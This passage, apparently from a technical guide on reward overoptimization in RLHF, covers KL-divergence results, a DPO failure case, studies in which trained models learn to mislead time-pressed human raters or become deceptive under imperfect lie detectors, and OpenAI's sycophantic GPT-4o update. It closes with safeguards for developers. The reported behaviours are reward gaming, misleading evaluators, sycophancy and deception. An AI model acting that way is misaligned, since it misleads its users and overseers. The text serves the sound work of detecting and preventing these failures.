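where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back to zero at about 148. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. In these experiments the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It didn't give a better true score at the same distance from the starting model.

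The Tülu 2 experiments show the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4 labelled the reward model's training pairs and also judged AlpacaEval 2. Weakening the KL penalty raised the AlpacaEval score but lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Over three passes of training, AlpacaEval kept improving, but instruction following on IFEval peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K peaked at the end of it. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have kept training while the model got worse on the other two benchmarks.

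Offline DPO can also produce unexpected behaviour. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference model produces each of the first two half the time and never produces the third. The only preference pair ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the trained model gives the second response zero probability, even if it gives 90% probability to the third, which nobody has judged.

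PPO can't make this mistake in the example, since the KL penalty would be infinite. But a real language model gives almost every response some probability, so the penalty is finite. A reward model fitted to that one pair might score the third response highly, and PPO would then favour it too. However, PPO would sample the third response during training, so the developer would have a chance to notice it.

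### When people's approval is the reward

People make systematic mistakes too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people only a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to reading questions and solutions to programming problems. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, people approved more of its answers, but the answers weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

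This also makes further labelling less useful. Suppose raters accept 80% of right answers, and the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40% to 64%. The difference between these two rates, $J$, sets how fast a policy learns from noisy verdicts, and it falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish separate tests of each change, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

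The usual tests did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The users' approval was a poor safeguard because OpenAI had trained the model partly on that kind of approval.

The choice of algorithm can affect how much harm an imperfect judge does. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that when an imperfect lie detector helped label the data, GRPO could produce far more deceptive models than DPO.

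### Warning signs and safeguards

The clearest warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent measure stays flat or falls. The developer therefore needs at least one judge that isn't used in training and is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the training judge. For tasks with known answers, accuracy works better than another model's ratings.

Human raters can serve as the independent judge if the developer checks them too. For example, the developer can mix problems with known answers into their work and record what share of wrong answers they accept. With 200 wrong answers in each check, a rise of about 10 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. If this share is rising, raters need more time, better tools or expert help before anyone trains on their labels again.

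It also helps to save checkpoints throughout training and record each one's KL divergence from the starting model. The developer can then plot the independent score against KL divergence and keep the checkpoint near the peak, even if the training reward was still rising. If the KL divergence suddenly jumps, the developer should read some of the highest-scoring responses, because a reward model's mistakes tend to be concentrated among them.

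A weak reward model needs a stronger KL penalty. In the Tülu 2 experiments, scores under a weak penalty dropped sharply with the 13-billion-parameter reward model but held up much better with the 70-billion-parameter one. For each new reward signal, short runs with and without it can show whether it weakens a behavior that the other signals helped maintain.

Before training, the developer should decide what results on tests of behaviours such as sycophancy would stop a release. The developer should also keep these tests out of the reward, because once the policy trains on a test, a good score on it is much weaker evidence that the behaviour has improved.
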